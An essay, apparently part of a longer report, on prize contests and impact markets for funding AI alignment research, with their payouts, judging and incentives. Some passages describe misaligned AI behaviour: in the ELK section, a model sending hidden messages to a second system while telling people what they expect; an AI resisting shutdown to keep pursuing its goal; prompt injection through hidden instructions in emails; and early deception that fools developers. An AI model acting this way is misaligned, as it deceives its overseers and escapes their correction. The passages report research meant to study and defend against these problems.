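The money was probably a minor part of the incentive. The organisers announced $5,000 for the first round, which is about $125 for each of the 40 entries, although nobody knew in advance how many entries there would be. SilentCal, a reader who began to put some effort into alignment because of the prize, was confident that the money wasn't the reason. He guessed that the prize had motivated him by showing that serious researchers wanted input from amateurs like him, which he only took in when he saw that he had once argued with one of the winners on the site. Everitt said the recognition mattered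 more to him than the money.

It is harder to tell whether the prize brought in newcomers who stayed. One reader noted that none of the winners seemed to have a full-time project outside alignment. Turner replied that he had been working on molecule design and finishing coursework, and had developed his first winning idea in his spare time, for 5 to 10 hours a week. But he had developed it for an application to a research centre and a statistics project, so the prize had not prompted the work. Slepnev concluded from the exchange that a competition for the best work was a poor way to bring in beginners, who need gradual rewards, and that a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring might work better.

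All of this comes from people who chose to comment under the announcements, many of them to thank the organisers. People who had never heard of the prize or had ignored it were unlikely to comment. Turner suggested surveying the applicants. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons he had learned, but a reader who later looked for the post couldn't find it.

### Feedback

Slepnev also emailed comments to entrants, including some who won nothing, and published a summary of the advice he had given most often. Maxwell said comments that engaged with his writing could be almost more rewarding than money. Grant-makers can comment on a proposal, but not on arguments the applicant hasn't written yet.

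The offer of feedback also reduced a problem with public entries by giving entrants a reason to submit early. One reader pointed out that rivals could build on the ideas in an early post and submit something better, so entrants had a reason to wait until the deadline. Berick Cook sent his first entry too late to receive feedback before the deadline, and entered the second round earlier in the hope of getting some.

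Winning also brought attention. A reader worked through Everitt and Hutter's paper and posted detailed objections, and Everitt said he would update the draft. Slepnev refused to publish a list of all the entries because he thought much of the prize's value came from directing readers only to the winners. The drawback was the time the prize took the organisers, who warned that they might not be able to comment on every entry if too many people entered. LessWrong's summary lists this time as one of the prize's two bottlenecks, along with its lack of prestige.

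### A similar prize that ran for three years

For three years, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran a prize for the best writing on its own forum. In the final round, which covered May to July 2021, it awarded $4,200 for posts and $125 for each of ten comments. CEA then ended the prize, saying that its best evidence, both qualitative and quantitative, suggested that the prize was not a strong incentive for most authors. It did not publish that evidence with the decision, but the prize had run for much longer than the AI Alignment Prize.

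Several readers were sorry to lose the prize because it helped them decide what to read. One said it had improved their own posts only slightly but had led them to read more good ones. The same reader argued that the forum needed something like LessWrong's annual review to identify its best work.

### The LessWrong Annual Review

LessWrong began this review in late 2019 with posts from 2018. *The LessWrong 2018 Review* explains that comments and votes on new posts favour clickbaity and controversial posts, while careful posts attract fewer comments because they give readers less to criticise. The organisers were most confident that they should judge older posts, because after a year readers can tell whether an exciting idea became a useful tool.

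*Are we full of bullshit?*, which opened the latest review in December 2025, describes three phases. First, users nominate posts by voting for them. Posts with at least two positive votes go on to a month of discussion, in which people write reviews explaining how a post helped them or where it went wrong. Posts with at least one review go to a final vote.

Each voter has 500 points. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45, so a voter could give 11 posts a vote of strength 9 or 50 posts a vote of strength 4. Strong votes use disproportionately more points, which discourages voters from putting everything behind a few favourites. One reader complained that very active users have more influence because only they have read enough to use all their points. The organisers also give more weight to users with greater voting power on the site.

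According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, LessWrong users nominated 671 of the 4,826 posts written in 2024, and 196 of these received a review and a positive vote total. After 94 people had written reviews and 363 had voted, LessWrong chose 50 posts to display as the best of the year.

The money has varied a good deal from year to year.

| Posts from | Prizes announced | To authors | To reviewers |
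|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | December 2020 | $2,000 offered | Up to $2,000 offered |
| 2019 | December 2021 | $2,000 | Up to $2,000 offered |
| 2020 | February 2022 | $13,540, including readers' donations and matching | $3,600 |
| 2021 | January and February 2023 | About $16,300, of which one author declined $1,000 | At least $4,425 |
| 2022 | During the review | None listed | At least $1,300 |
| 2023 and 2024 | None listed | None listed | None listed |

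LessWrong's overview of its reviews lists no prizes for authors after the 2021 review. The posts that opened and closed the latest review don't mention money. Winners now get a prominent place on the site, with artwork on their pages.

Raemon, who ran the 2021 prizes, was unsure how much the money meant to people. In *Prizes for the 2021 Review*, he awarded between $100 and $800 a post and said he would have wanted to pay significantly more before FTX collapsed. But many authors already worked full-time at organisations that gave them time to write, so the prize was more like a nice bonus. One reader thanked him for an unexpected boon, which suggests that this person had not been thinking about the money beforehand.

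The reviewers' prizes had a better chance of changing what people did. Raemon announced payments while reviewing was still going on, and said in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* that he aimed to give at least $50 to $100 for every review that showed some effort. He also invited people unsure of the payoff to contact him and work something out first. A reviewer needed only a few hours and could expect payment within weeks, so delay and uncertainty were much less likely to deter reviewers than people writing posts.

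### What a longer wait is worth

The AI Alignment Prize announced its first winners two weeks after the deadline. LessWrong judges posts when they are between one and two years old, and in the early years it took a long time to pay. Someone who wrote a post in January 2018 waited almost three years for any prize money. That delay raises the break-even reward by about a third at a discount rate of 10% a year, and more than doubles it at 30%. The chance of winning matters even more. LessWrong users wrote about 4,250 posts in 2021, so the $16,300 comes to less than $4 a post. Most of those posts were never serious candidates, but even a good author could not have planned to live on the money.

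Waiting lets judges see how people have used a piece of work. Raemon found the published conversation between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky on the difficulty of alignment hard to read, with no easily digestible takeaways. He still gave it $600, because he thought it had started some of the most important conversations in the field. Judges reading it in the first two weeks after publication could only have guessed this. Reviews also give authors a reason to return to old work. During the 2019 review, Turner rewrote a post from that year on why AI systems might seek power.

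For other work, waiting to award a prize added little. *Embedded Agency* won $7,500 from the AI Alignment Prize within months of publication. Two years later, LessWrong gave Demski and Garrabrant $200 each for the opening post of the same series.

The later judges also come from the same community that originally liked the posts. One reader of *Are we full of bullshit?* objected that the process looks for good posts but doesn't try to expose popular ones that turned out to be wrong. A LessWrong team member answered that anyone can find those by comparing the original votes with the review's results. Another reader pointed out that criticising a weak post can help it, because a post needs at least one review to reach the final vote, and a hostile review counts.

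## Prizes for questions set in advance, 2022 to 2025

In the AI Alignment Prize, authors could enter almost any new work on alignment, including ideas they had already half written up. Between 2022 and 2025, other organisers ran narrower contests, publicly describing a problem and how they would choose the winners. These were inducement prizes in the full sense. Organisers of such prizes have more to do beforehand, because they must find a problem that outsiders can make progress on and write rules for judging that progress. Entrants can tell sooner whether they are on the right track, but because they all work on the same problem, many may come up with the same answer.

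| Contest | Money announced | Largest award made | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELK prize, 2022 | $5,000 to $50,000 per proposal | $20,000 | $274,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | $250,000, including a $100,000 grand prize | $5,000 | About $50,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–23 | Up to $100,000 | $16,000 | At least $57,000 |
| SafeBench, 2024–25 | $250,000, including three prizes of $50,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |

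### Getting a model to report what it knows

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, ran its contest in January and February 2022. The contest was on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to answer questions honestly when it knows the answer and the people checking it don't.

ARC's standard example is a diamond in a vault, watched by a camera. A thief steals it and covers the camera with a screen that shows the diamond still in place. A model that predicts events in the vault may represent the theft internally, but a person watching the video sees nothing wrong. If someone asks whether the diamond is safe, the model could report what it represents internally or what a person watching the video would believe. The two strategies give the same answers whenever the people who label the training data are right. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK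 And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that training then doesn't favor the truthful strategy.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already published a list of counterexamples, situations in which known training methods would fail. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposed method earned $5,000 if it survived all of them, so that ARC would need a new counterexample to defeat it. A proposal could earn $50,000 if ARC had not considered it before and either found it promising enough or needed a new idea to break it. The criteria were unusually clear for a question that has no numerical score, because entrants could check their own ideas against the list and ARC offered to tell anyone who sent a rough outline whether it might qualify.

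ARC also paid $11,000 to four people for proposals that already existed. These were recognition awards within an inducement prize, and they were useful because ARC then required later entrants to beat the counterexamples to those proposals as well.

*ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and gave a total of $70,000 to eight of them. By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Entrants won an average of about $2,300 per proposal in the first round and about $1,200 afterwards. Later entrants may have been weaker, but they also had to address any counterexamples ARC had posted in the meantime.

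The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC's researchers. Several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to them, but most explored approaches ARC had already considered. None solved the problem, and ARC described a way to defeat each main family of proposals. Afterwards, one of its researchers put the chance of a solution that works in every case at perhaps a third.

ARC admitted that its judging was rough. The judges made many fuzzy calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. They expected that they had made mistakes but said they didn't have time to correct them. One entrant argued at length in the comments that the judges' counterexample didn't apply to their proposal. ARC replied that it might have misunderstood the proposal, and sketched a different counterexample that still needed working out. When entries are written proposals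 for an unsolved problem, a judge can be wrong about whether one meets even a fairly precise rule.

### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Language models usually improve at tasks as developers make them larger. Inverse scaling is the opposite pattern, in which larger models do worse at a task. The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize, researchers at FAR AI, New York University (NYU) and elsewhere, suspected that this often happens where the training objective, predicting the next word of a text, conflicts with what people want from a model. NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* offered a $100,000 grand prize and $150,000 in other prizes for finding important tasks that show inverse scaling. The contest ran from June to October 2022.

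This contest had the most detailed rules of the four. An entry was a dataset of at least 300 test questions. The judges considered how steep and steady the decline was, whether it appeared in different families of models, and whether the effect survived when someone rebuilt the dataset from its description. They also considered whether the task mattered for safety, whether the result was new and surprising, and how fully the examples covered the task. They tested entries on private models from Anthropic so that entrants could not tune their questions to the public ones. A $5,000 third prize required an acceptable mark on every criterion, a $20,000 second prize also required some top marks, and the grand prize required top marks on every criterion.

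Even so, the organisers had trouble wording the criteria. During the contest they found that two of the four permitted performance measures could show inverse scaling where there was none, for instance if an entrant added irrelevant information to one of the questions being compared. They reserved the right to change the criteria if people gamed them. Delaney describes this danger, but here the organisers had numbers to work with and could see it happening.

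The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize received over 80 submissions and awarded eleven third prizes, but no second prizes or grand prize, according to McKenzie, Lyzhov, Pieler and colleagues' *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners*. Eleven prizes of $5,000 come to $55,000, but they paid only winners who were eligible for money, and Open Philanthropy granted $49,500 to support the contest. They therefore spent roughly a fifth of the advertised pool.

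One winning task tells the model to redefine π as 462 and asks for its first digit. Larger models are more likely to answer 3. Another asks for a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" but ends in "heavy", and larger models are more likely to finish the familiar saying. A third tests the simple inference that John has no pet, given that he has no dog and would have one if he had any pet. A reader noticed that the correct answer in this dataset always seemed to be yes, so a growing tendency to answer no would look like a decline in logical ability. The organisers later added a caveat about the task to the released data.

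### Whether inverse scaling lasted

In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov, Pieler and colleagues (2023) analysed the eleven datasets from the Inverse Scaling Prize and gave four likely causes for larger models doing worse on them. Larger models may prefer memorised text to the instructions in the prompt, imitate undesirable patterns in their training data, mistake a hard task for an easier one inside it, or learn the wrong lesson from correct but misleading examples.

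The trend might reverse once models are large enough to stop confusing the task with an easier one. Suppose a model is asked which of "dog" and "pigeon" a beagle is not. A small model has not learned what a beagle is, so it guesses and is right about half the time. A larger one has learned that beagles are dogs but fails to account for the "not", so it answers "dog" and is nearly always wrong. A still larger model accounts for the "not" and answers "pigeon". Performance falls and then rises as models grow, which researchers call U-shaped scaling.

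The organisers expected this for some tasks. By the time they announced the final winners, Google researchers had found the pattern in two of the four first-round tasks. Google's team then tested larger models on all eleven tasks and found that scores on most of them turned upwards. Showing the model one worked example, or asking it to reason step by step, helped further. In the comments under *Inverse Scaling Prize*, a reader reported that GPT-4 also reversed the trend. Another pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether this was due to the model's size or to training on such mistakes, and suggested that future contests keep half of the winning tasks secret. A later article in Communications of the ACM reported that many of the problems had disappeared in larger models.

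In a prompt injection, someone hides new instructions in text that a model is supposed to process, and the model follows them. The organisers expected this problem to last longer because a language model's training does not separate the instructions it should obey from the text it should only read.

One reader, who thought later models had settled the matter, called the contest mainly a cautionary lesson about extrapolating trends, and saw a use for that lesson in safety. A model's first attempts at deception might be so clumsy that it does worse than a smaller, more straightforward model, and developers might conclude that deception is easy to catch just before larger models become good at it. The organisers probably would not have predicted this as the main result. They had asked for tasks that reveal lasting flaws but received a well-studied set of temporary ones. A funder who had waited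 a year before judging would have known the flaws were temporary, but would have paid researchers much later, and researchers might have had no collection of tasks on which to discover the reversal.

### Goal misgeneralisation and shutdown

The AI Alignment Awards, a contest open to anyone, offered up to $100,000 for work on two problems. Open Philanthropy supported it with $75,000. The first problem was goal misgeneralisation, which *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* defines as a system trained by reward and penalty keeping its abilities in a new situation but pursuing the wrong goal. The second was the shutdown problem, which is part of corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. An advanced AI system with almost any goal may have a reason to resist shutdown, since it cannot achieve the goal once people have turned it off.

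The AI Alignment Awards contest received 118 submissions. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* reports seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five honourable mentions of $1,000. Thane Ruthenis received $11,000 for an account of where goal misgeneralisation comes from. These figures imply that the organisers paid out at least $57,000 in all.

Critics objected to the format. Entrants could start with a 500-word essay, and about ten undergraduate and graduate students read the essays before more experienced judges saw any of them. One commenter said it was an essay contest and that calling it a research contest might offend actual researchers. The commenter also thought the senior judges came from a small group who believe alignment needs a scientific revolution, and wondered how more modest proposals would do.

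The organisers replied that they wanted more people to think about the core questions and had not designed the contest for established researchers. They agreed that precise criteria and a varied panel are better when possible, but said nobody had yet defined these problems well enough for precise grading. This is a fair defence of using student readers, who cost less than experts and only had to find the promising essays, but it doesn't address the worry about the senior panel. Entrants had no list of counterexamples to check against and no measured trend, so they had to guess what a few people would find convincing, much as they had in the AI Alignment Prize.

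### SafeBench

From 2024 to 2025, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, ran SafeBench, a competition that offered $250,000 for new benchmarks that help measure or reduce risks from AI. The philanthropy Schmidt Sciences funded it. Benchmarks are standard tests that developers can use to compare AI systems, and researchers already know how to make them. The Center awarded all eight prizes, three of $50,000 and five of $20,000.

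The winners included Cybench, a set of hacking challenges taken from professional competitions, and AgentDojo, which tests whether an attacker can take over an AI assistant by hiding instructions in the emails or documents it reads. The Inverse Scaling organisers had expected this weakness to last. Developers and government testers have since used both benchmarks.

A benchmark is easier to reward than a proposal for solving corrigibility, because a funder can read the paper, run the test and see whether other people adopt it. Benchmarks are also more likely to be built without a prize. University groups publish them as an ordinary part of their careers, and Cybench and AgentDojo came out months before the deadline. A $50,000 prize may have led such groups to choose a safety topic over another one, or to put more effort into a test they had planned. It is hard to tell from the winners alone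 whether it did, since nobody knows what they would have built without the prize.

### When nobody wins the top prize

Suppose 80 equally good entrants compete for the Inverse Scaling pool, and all expect the organisers to award every prize. Each has a one in 80 chance of winning the $100,000 grand prize, worth $1,250 on average. The five second prizes are worth another $1,250 per entrant, and the ten third prizes are worth $625. The total is $3,125, or about $78 an hour if an entry takes 40 hours.

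The organisers awarded eleven third prizes and no others, an average of about $690 per entrant, or $17 an hour. Prizes that nobody won made up four fifths of the money entrants might have hoped for.

The organisers had warned that some prizes might go unawarded, and withholding them was reasonable from their side, since they would have gained little by paying $100,000 for a task that didn't matter. Many entries were narrow, with examples generated from a single template. But the organisers also concluded afterwards that tasks on which performance declines robustly, and which reveal something important and could lead to harm, might be very rare. If so, the chance of success for the top prizes, $p$ in the opening section's break-even formula, may have been close to zero from the start, whatever the entrants did. Neither side knew this when the contest opened. An entrant with some experience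 of such contests would discount a large headline figure the next time.

ARC didn't award its top prize of $50,000 either, but entrants lost less as a result because ARC had not limited the number of smaller prizes. Anyone who met the standard received at least $5,000 regardless of how others did, whereas entrants for a fixed pool compete for a set number of places. Without a limit, the funder can't know the total cost in advance. ARC paid $274,000, five times what the Inverse Scaling organisers spent from a prize that sounded larger.

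As well as paying prizes, the Inverse Scaling organisers invited the winners to be co-authors of the resulting paper (McKenzie and colleagues). A student who hopes to do a doctorate might well value the publication more than the $5,000.

### The same idea many times

ARC's list of successful proposals groups 29 entries under six strategies. Sixteen entries share one strategy, which is to reward the model for answers that help a second AI system do some task, on the theory that true answers carry more useful information than what a person would believe. ARC replied that the model could instead pass hidden messages to the second system, by varying its phrasing or encoding information in its answers to questions that no person can check, while still telling people what they expect to hear. Many entrants had added safeguards against the simple version of this trick, and ARC needed a more elaborate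 version to defeat those safeguards.

A funder needs an idea only once, and a researcher with a grant to work on ELK would probably have written it up once. The cost of the duplication depends on how long people spent. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, spent 20 to 30 hours reading about the problem and writing proposals. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* says ARC would have given him $15,000 if he had not been on its board. If the average proposal took 25 hours, which is only a guess from that one case, the 197 proposals took about 4,900 hours, or 29 months of full-time work. At the $10,000 a month that Christiano had usually offered in grants in 2017, that time would have cost about $290,000, slightly more than ARC paid.

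ARC's contest may have paid about as much for researchers' time as grants would, with much of that time spent on repeated ideas. But ARC said it mainly wanted people to understand the problem well enough to start contributing. If sixteen people or teams work out the same plausible method and most of them then patch its obvious flaw, ARC has found people who can do this kind of thinking. The duplication is therefore much less wasteful if the funder is looking for people rather than answers.

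Judging can take a lot of skilled time, which limits how much of it is worthwhile. Spending three hours on each ELK proposal would take almost 600 hours, or about three and a half months of full-time work by someone who could otherwise do alignment research. The Inverse Scaling team thanked 17 volunteer reviewers besides its own nine members, for a contest with about 80 entries, and planned to have contractors check that the labelled answers were correct. That is a lot of work to distribute $55,000. It is easier to justify if the judges also learn from the entries, as ARC's researchers did from some of theirs.

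In 2023 Open Philanthropy held a contest, with prizes from $25,000 to $75,000, for essays that might change its views on when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) cautioned that another panel could reasonably have picked other winners. Even an excellent essay needs a good deal of luck to win such a contest, and more effort from the judges would not have made every decision reliable.

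### Newcomers

The usual argument for contests over grants is that judges can assess the work without knowing who did it. The four contests give this some support. ARC paid $10,000 to a winner who went by "P" and asked to remain anonymous, which would be difficult in most grant applications. Karnofsky was already well known, but he had never written machine learning code or read a textbook on the subject, and his proposals still met ARC's standard. He thought the ELK write-up required only a basic idea of how deep learning works.

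However, people already in the field also won many of the prizes. ARC's winners include Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar, who worked together at DeepMind, and Abram Demski and John Maxwell, who had both won money in the AI Alignment Prize. Ruthenis won in the ELK contest before the Alignment Awards. Open contests admit newcomers but reserve no prizes for them, and experienced researchers are better at the task. Experienced researchers also don't need a grant application to be noticed, so paying them does little to support the argument about credentials.

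Repeat winners could mean that contests help keep people in the field, or that the same few people enter everything. To tell which is true, organisers would have to follow up all the entrants, including those who lost, and compare them with similar people who didn't enter.

A contest can also be a way to hire. The organiser of a prize for theoretical alignment research at ALTER, an Israeli non-profit, wrote in *Prize and fast track to alignment research at ALTER* that the prize's main purpose was to recruit researchers. The organiser promised contestants no mentoring and saw this as an advantage, because the contest would select people who can work with little guidance. That ability is hard to judge from an interview or a short application. But beginners who would become good researchers with some help are likely to lose.

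Alignment may also contain few questions that outsiders can usefully answer in a few weeks. ARC's experience suggests this, since most proposals repeated ideas its staff had already considered. The Inverse Scaling Prize suited outsiders better, because finding odd failures in a model takes time and imagination more than theory, and about 80 groups searching in different places could find things a small team would miss.

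### Working before the money arrives

ARC's $1,000 honorable mentions partly compensated some entrants who didn't win a prize, but 141 of the 197 proposals earned no money. Someone with a salary or a university place can treat a few evenings' work as a hobby with a chance of payment, but someone who needs several months to produce a result can't treat the work that way.

Even a prize winner depends on the funder being able to pay. In 2022 the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that would inform its assumptions about the future of AI. In November, before the 23 December deadline, FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's staff resigned. Nick Beckstead, a former staff member, wrote on CEA's forum that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. An entrant who had already spent a couple of weeks on research for the contest, and had planned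 five more, asked in *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced* whether someone else would fund the prizes.

Open Philanthropy stepped in with the 2023 essay contest that Schukraft later reported on, launching it in March and announcing the winners in late September. The largest prize was $75,000 instead of $1.5 million, so anyone who had weighed several weeks of unpaid work against the original offer had relied on figures that no longer applied. The Future Fund was also supposed to fund the Inverse Scaling Prize, whose final entries arrived two weeks before the bankruptcy. The organisers recorded Open Philanthropy as the new funder the following March. Those winners were eventually paid, but for some months they could not have known they would be. A grant recipient whose funder collapses can also be in trouble, but has usually received at least part of the money before starting.

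In 2026 the most visible prize of this kind is the ARC Prize, which is outside safety work and has no connection with the Alignment Research Center. It is a capabilities contest that rewards AI systems for solving puzzles people find easy. ARC Prize reported that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries to its 2025 competition, and that after two years nobody had won the grand prize. The organisers can score entries automatically on puzzles the teams have never seen, so they can accept more entries than any panel of alignment researchers could read.

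For 2026 the organisers added two milestone prizes partway through the competition, for the best solutions that teams had made public by then. ARC Prize has awarded the first, worth $37,500. Teams can win money without waiting for a grand prize that may never be awarded, and rivals can build on the published solutions during the rest of the contest, which reduces repeated work. A team still has to support itself until the first milestone, and an organiser in AI safety would need a way to rank unfinished work on a question like corrigibility.

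## AI Safety Impact Markets and the problem of harmful gambles

Entrants in the contests of 2022 to 2025 had to support themselves until the judges decided. In an impact market, investors fund the work during that time. In 2021 Dony Christie, Dawn Drescher (who wrote her early posts as Denis) and Matt Brooks began to plan such a market, called Impact Markets. They never found the retro funders it needed, and the project turned into GiveWiki, a site that recommends charities. Their plan also drew the strongest objection to impact markets so far, that they can make it profitable to start projects that everyone expects to do harm.

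### A market without buyers

*Toward Impact Markets*, the founders' March 2022 proposal, describes a funder that pays for conferences. The funder needs a day to assess each proposal, and only one in five conferences goes well. If it waits until the conferences are over, it can pay five times the size of a grant for a good one and still save five days of assessment. Investors, rather than the funder, would pick the teams. The founders expected investors from many countries and professions to notice projects that a foundation would miss or find too small to examine.

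GiveWiki's *A fresh FAQ on impact markets* also estimates that such a market would probably be between 60 and 11,000 times as efficient as ordinary grants. The estimate multiplies guesses for six advantages, such as more seed money and investors' wider social circles. The founders didn't greatly trust it, since multiplying several guesses easily produces a large number. Each guess also had a minimum of 1, meaning no improvement, so the model could not have found a market worse than grants. The founders conceded that some factor might really be below 1 and that they had left out rare disasters.

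In June 2022 the team ran a contest for forum posts, with a small web marketplace for the certificates. It also spent several months looking for outside funders and gave talks at effective altruism conferences. Two funders were interested. One was Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and said in his post *Impact Markets* that he hoped to run his next round of small grants this way. Both soon lost most of the money, which depended on FTX's Future Fund. Other funders were even harder to find after FTX collapsed.

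When an impact market loses its retro funders, $q$, the chance of payment, drops almost to zero for every project at once, leaving the market with nothing to offer investors, whereas a grant-maker that loses a donor just makes fewer grants. Even before this, most researchers were reluctant to issue certificates without a strong promise of money, because they had to define their plans, agree on shares with every contributor and promise never to issue an overlapping certificate.

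GiveWiki also concluded that in the United States only accredited investors, who are mostly rich people, could legally trade certificates with one another. Looking for a lawful way to run a market just for them might cost over $100,000 in legal fees and still fail. The team had dropped certificates from its plans by the spring of 2023.

### Scoring donors instead

The team still wanted to reward people who spot good projects early, but it now offered them influence instead of money. Donors record the gifts they have made. When a project is finished, evaluators score it, and its donors share the credit. Large gifts earn a bigger share, and so do early ones. Only the order of the gifts counts, so the second donor gets the same share whether she gives a day after the first or a year after. A donor's total score is

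$$D = \sum_j c_j s_j$$

where $c_j$ is the donor's share of the credit for project $j$ and $s_j$ is the evaluators' score for that project.

Suppose three people give to a project that evaluators later score at 200. Alex gave first and gets 35% of the credit, Avery gets 20%, and Ash, who gave last but gave the most, gets 45%. Their scores are 70, 40 and 90. If the project had scored 100, their scores would be 35, 20 and 45. When the site ranks projects for other visitors, it gives more weight to gifts from donors with high scores. People with money but little time can follow the ranking, so someone who knows the field and gives $100 may steer much larger sums. Drescher also limited each donor's influence. If a single donor accounts for more than 90% of a project's score, the site may ignore that donor's gifts until others have registered theirs.

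GiveWiki planned three phases. The first had only the scores, although a large funder could offer the top donors prizes, in cash or as a budget for regranting. The second would add play money, called impact credits, once the site had about 100 monthly users. In the third, people could sell these credits for dollars, much as companies trade carbon credits, and profit-seeking investors would join. The team put this phase in the distant future because it first had to solve the legal problems.

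The project took the name AI Safety Impact Markets in July 2023 and became GiveWiki that October. Drescher's *GiveWiki and the Markets of Impact* lists $250,000 in donor interest in May 2023. By the start of October, 38 donors had registered annual budgets totaling about $391,000, and the site had 46 projects. At the end of October, GiveWiki reported on CEA's forum that the total had reached $614,401, from about 50 donors. These were non-binding statements of interest. GiveWiki told people who knew the field that registering their gifts might let them influence some fraction of the money, probably less than 10%. Only 14 users were trying to influence the recommendations.

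GiveWiki's *The top AI safety bets for 2023*, published in November 2023, reports the results of the site's third and largest round of evaluations. The team recruited ten evaluators and asked them to score individual outputs, such as papers and events. After eight weeks, only two outputs had more than two evaluations, so the team dropped those scores and used the evaluators' overall credits for each organisation. The credits did not account for project costs, partly because the team had no cost data.

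The final recommendations depended heavily on which donors had registered. AI Safety Events, which organises social events at machine learning conferences, came second in the evaluators' credits but did not make the list of top projects because too few of its donors had recorded their gifts. The Simon Institute came ninth in the credits and tied for first place in the recommendations. GiveWiki warned that the small differences between the top projects probably meant little.

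The scores assess donors retrospectively, not researchers. Researchers funded through the site receive ordinary donations before they start work, so GiveWiki may help them find a donor but gives them no reason to start without one. It works more like regranting, with the public ranking in place of a donor who chooses the regranters.

GiveWiki reopened to all causes in April 2024, after about nine months of covering only AI safety. On her forum profile, Drescher still describes herself as GiveWiki's co-founder. She asks there for money for the co-founders' company, GoodX, either to cover running costs or to pay for finished projects, so the search for a retro funder has not ended.

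### A price that cannot fall below zero

In June 2022, while the team's forum contest was running, a forum user called Ofer and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that launching impact markets then seemed likely to do more harm than good. They held this view tentatively, and thought such markets could have very high potential if there were a reliable way to avoid the danger. Cotton-Barratt had bought certificates in the Impact Purchase and was working with Drescher's team on rules for issuing them. Their *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022) says that Ryan Carey, who had sold part of EA Melbourne, was probably the first to notice the problem.

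A certificate for a harmful project is worth nothing, the same as one for a project that had no effect, because nobody has to pay for the harm. If a project has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 90% chance of doing 50 units of harm, it does 35 units of net harm on average, but its certificate still has a positive expected value.

| Outcome | Chance | Effect on the world | Value of the certificate |
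|---|---|---|---|
| It works | 10% | +100 | 100 |
| It backfires | 90% | −50 | 0 |
| Average | | −35 | +10 |

If a retro funder will pay $10,000 per unit of good, the certificate is worth $1 million if the project works and $100,000 on average at the start. An investor who can carry out the project for $60,000 expects a profit of $40,000. She doesn't need to be mistaken about anything, and she may agree with everybody else that the project is a bad idea. In general, if outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and value $v_i$, then

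$$\text{value to the world} = \sum_i p_i v_i, \qquad \text{value of the certificate} = \sum_i p_i \max(v_i, 0)$$

The difference between the two is the average harm, which is 45 units here. Even if a backfire did 5,000 units of harm, the certificate's price would still be 10. Drescher had already named this problem "distribution mismatch". In a comment under *Being an individual alignment grantmaker*, she called it the main cause of her headaches over the previous months and said she wasn't confident that her proposed solutions were sufficient.

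Short selling doesn't help. A short seller borrows something, sells it and hopes to buy it back for less. But $100,000 is the correct price for this certificate, so anyone who bets that it will fall loses money on average.

A failed AI safety project can do more damage than a failed bed net distribution, which usually just wastes money. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt mention projects that publish dangerous information, run outreach campaigns that backfire, perform dangerous experiments, speed up AI development or intensify competition between AI companies. In a mild case from 2023, a GiveWiki evaluator worried that a paper on training models to write better code might have done harm overall by making AI more capable.

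In the comments under the post, one of the two authors used OpenAI as an example, without claiming that its founding was harmful. Even if everyone had believed in 2015 that OpenAI was a bad bet, investors who saw a 10% chance that some future funder would pay $1 billion for its certificates would have paid about $100 million for them at the start. The same author argued that people who try to reduce extreme risks get very little feedback, so nobody may be able to tell whether a project helped, even afterwards. This makes it harder for a retro funder to correct mistakes.

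The market would also attract such projects. GiveWiki itself says that impact markets suit speculative projects best, because a project with more than a 90% chance of success leaves investors little room for profit.

### Paying for what a project was worth beforehand

Drescher's main answer was a rule for retro funders called Attributed Impact. Under it, a retro funder estimates what a project was worth before anyone knew the result, and pays no more than that. The project in the table was worth −35, so a funder who follows the rule pays nothing even if it succeeds, and investors have no reason to back it.

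The rule relies on the funder's memory of the odds, and people tend to overestimate how likely a success was once they know it happened. Suppose the funder looks back on the success and thinks its chance was 40%. The project then seems to have been worth $0.4 \times 100 - 0.6 \times 50 = 10$, and the funder pays $100,000. But at the start, investors see only a one in ten chance of receiving that payment. That chance is worth $10,000, less than the $60,000 cost, so in this example the ceiling still deters them even though the funder badly misjudges the odds.

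The ceiling also stops good projects. A project might have a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 90% chance of doing nothing. It was worth 10 units beforehand, so a funder who applies the ceiling literally pays $100,000 for a success, and investors again expect only $10,000. They would not put up $60,000 for the project, even though it is worth $100,000 to the funder on average. The funder could instead use the forecast only to reject bad bets, and pay the full $1 million for a success that passes. That makes the harmless project attractive to investors, but a funder who misremembers 10% as 40% would then pay $1 million for the harmful one as well. Any later estimate above one in three would have the same effect.

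A funder who follows either version has to reconstruct what a reasonable person would have predicted before the project began. The main attraction of paying afterwards was that funders could skip that work. One commenter, who came to accept the objection, suggested that projects publish their plans before they start, so that people could say then whether anyone should pay for them. This would help the funder remember what was planned, but only if somebody spends time reading the plans.

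Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also worried that the price depends on the most generous buyer. If nine careful funders refuse to pay for a reckless project that happened to succeed, and one careless funder would pay $1 million, investors need to consider only the careless one. They thought a simple rule, such as buying whatever impact one likes, would spread more easily than a complicated one.

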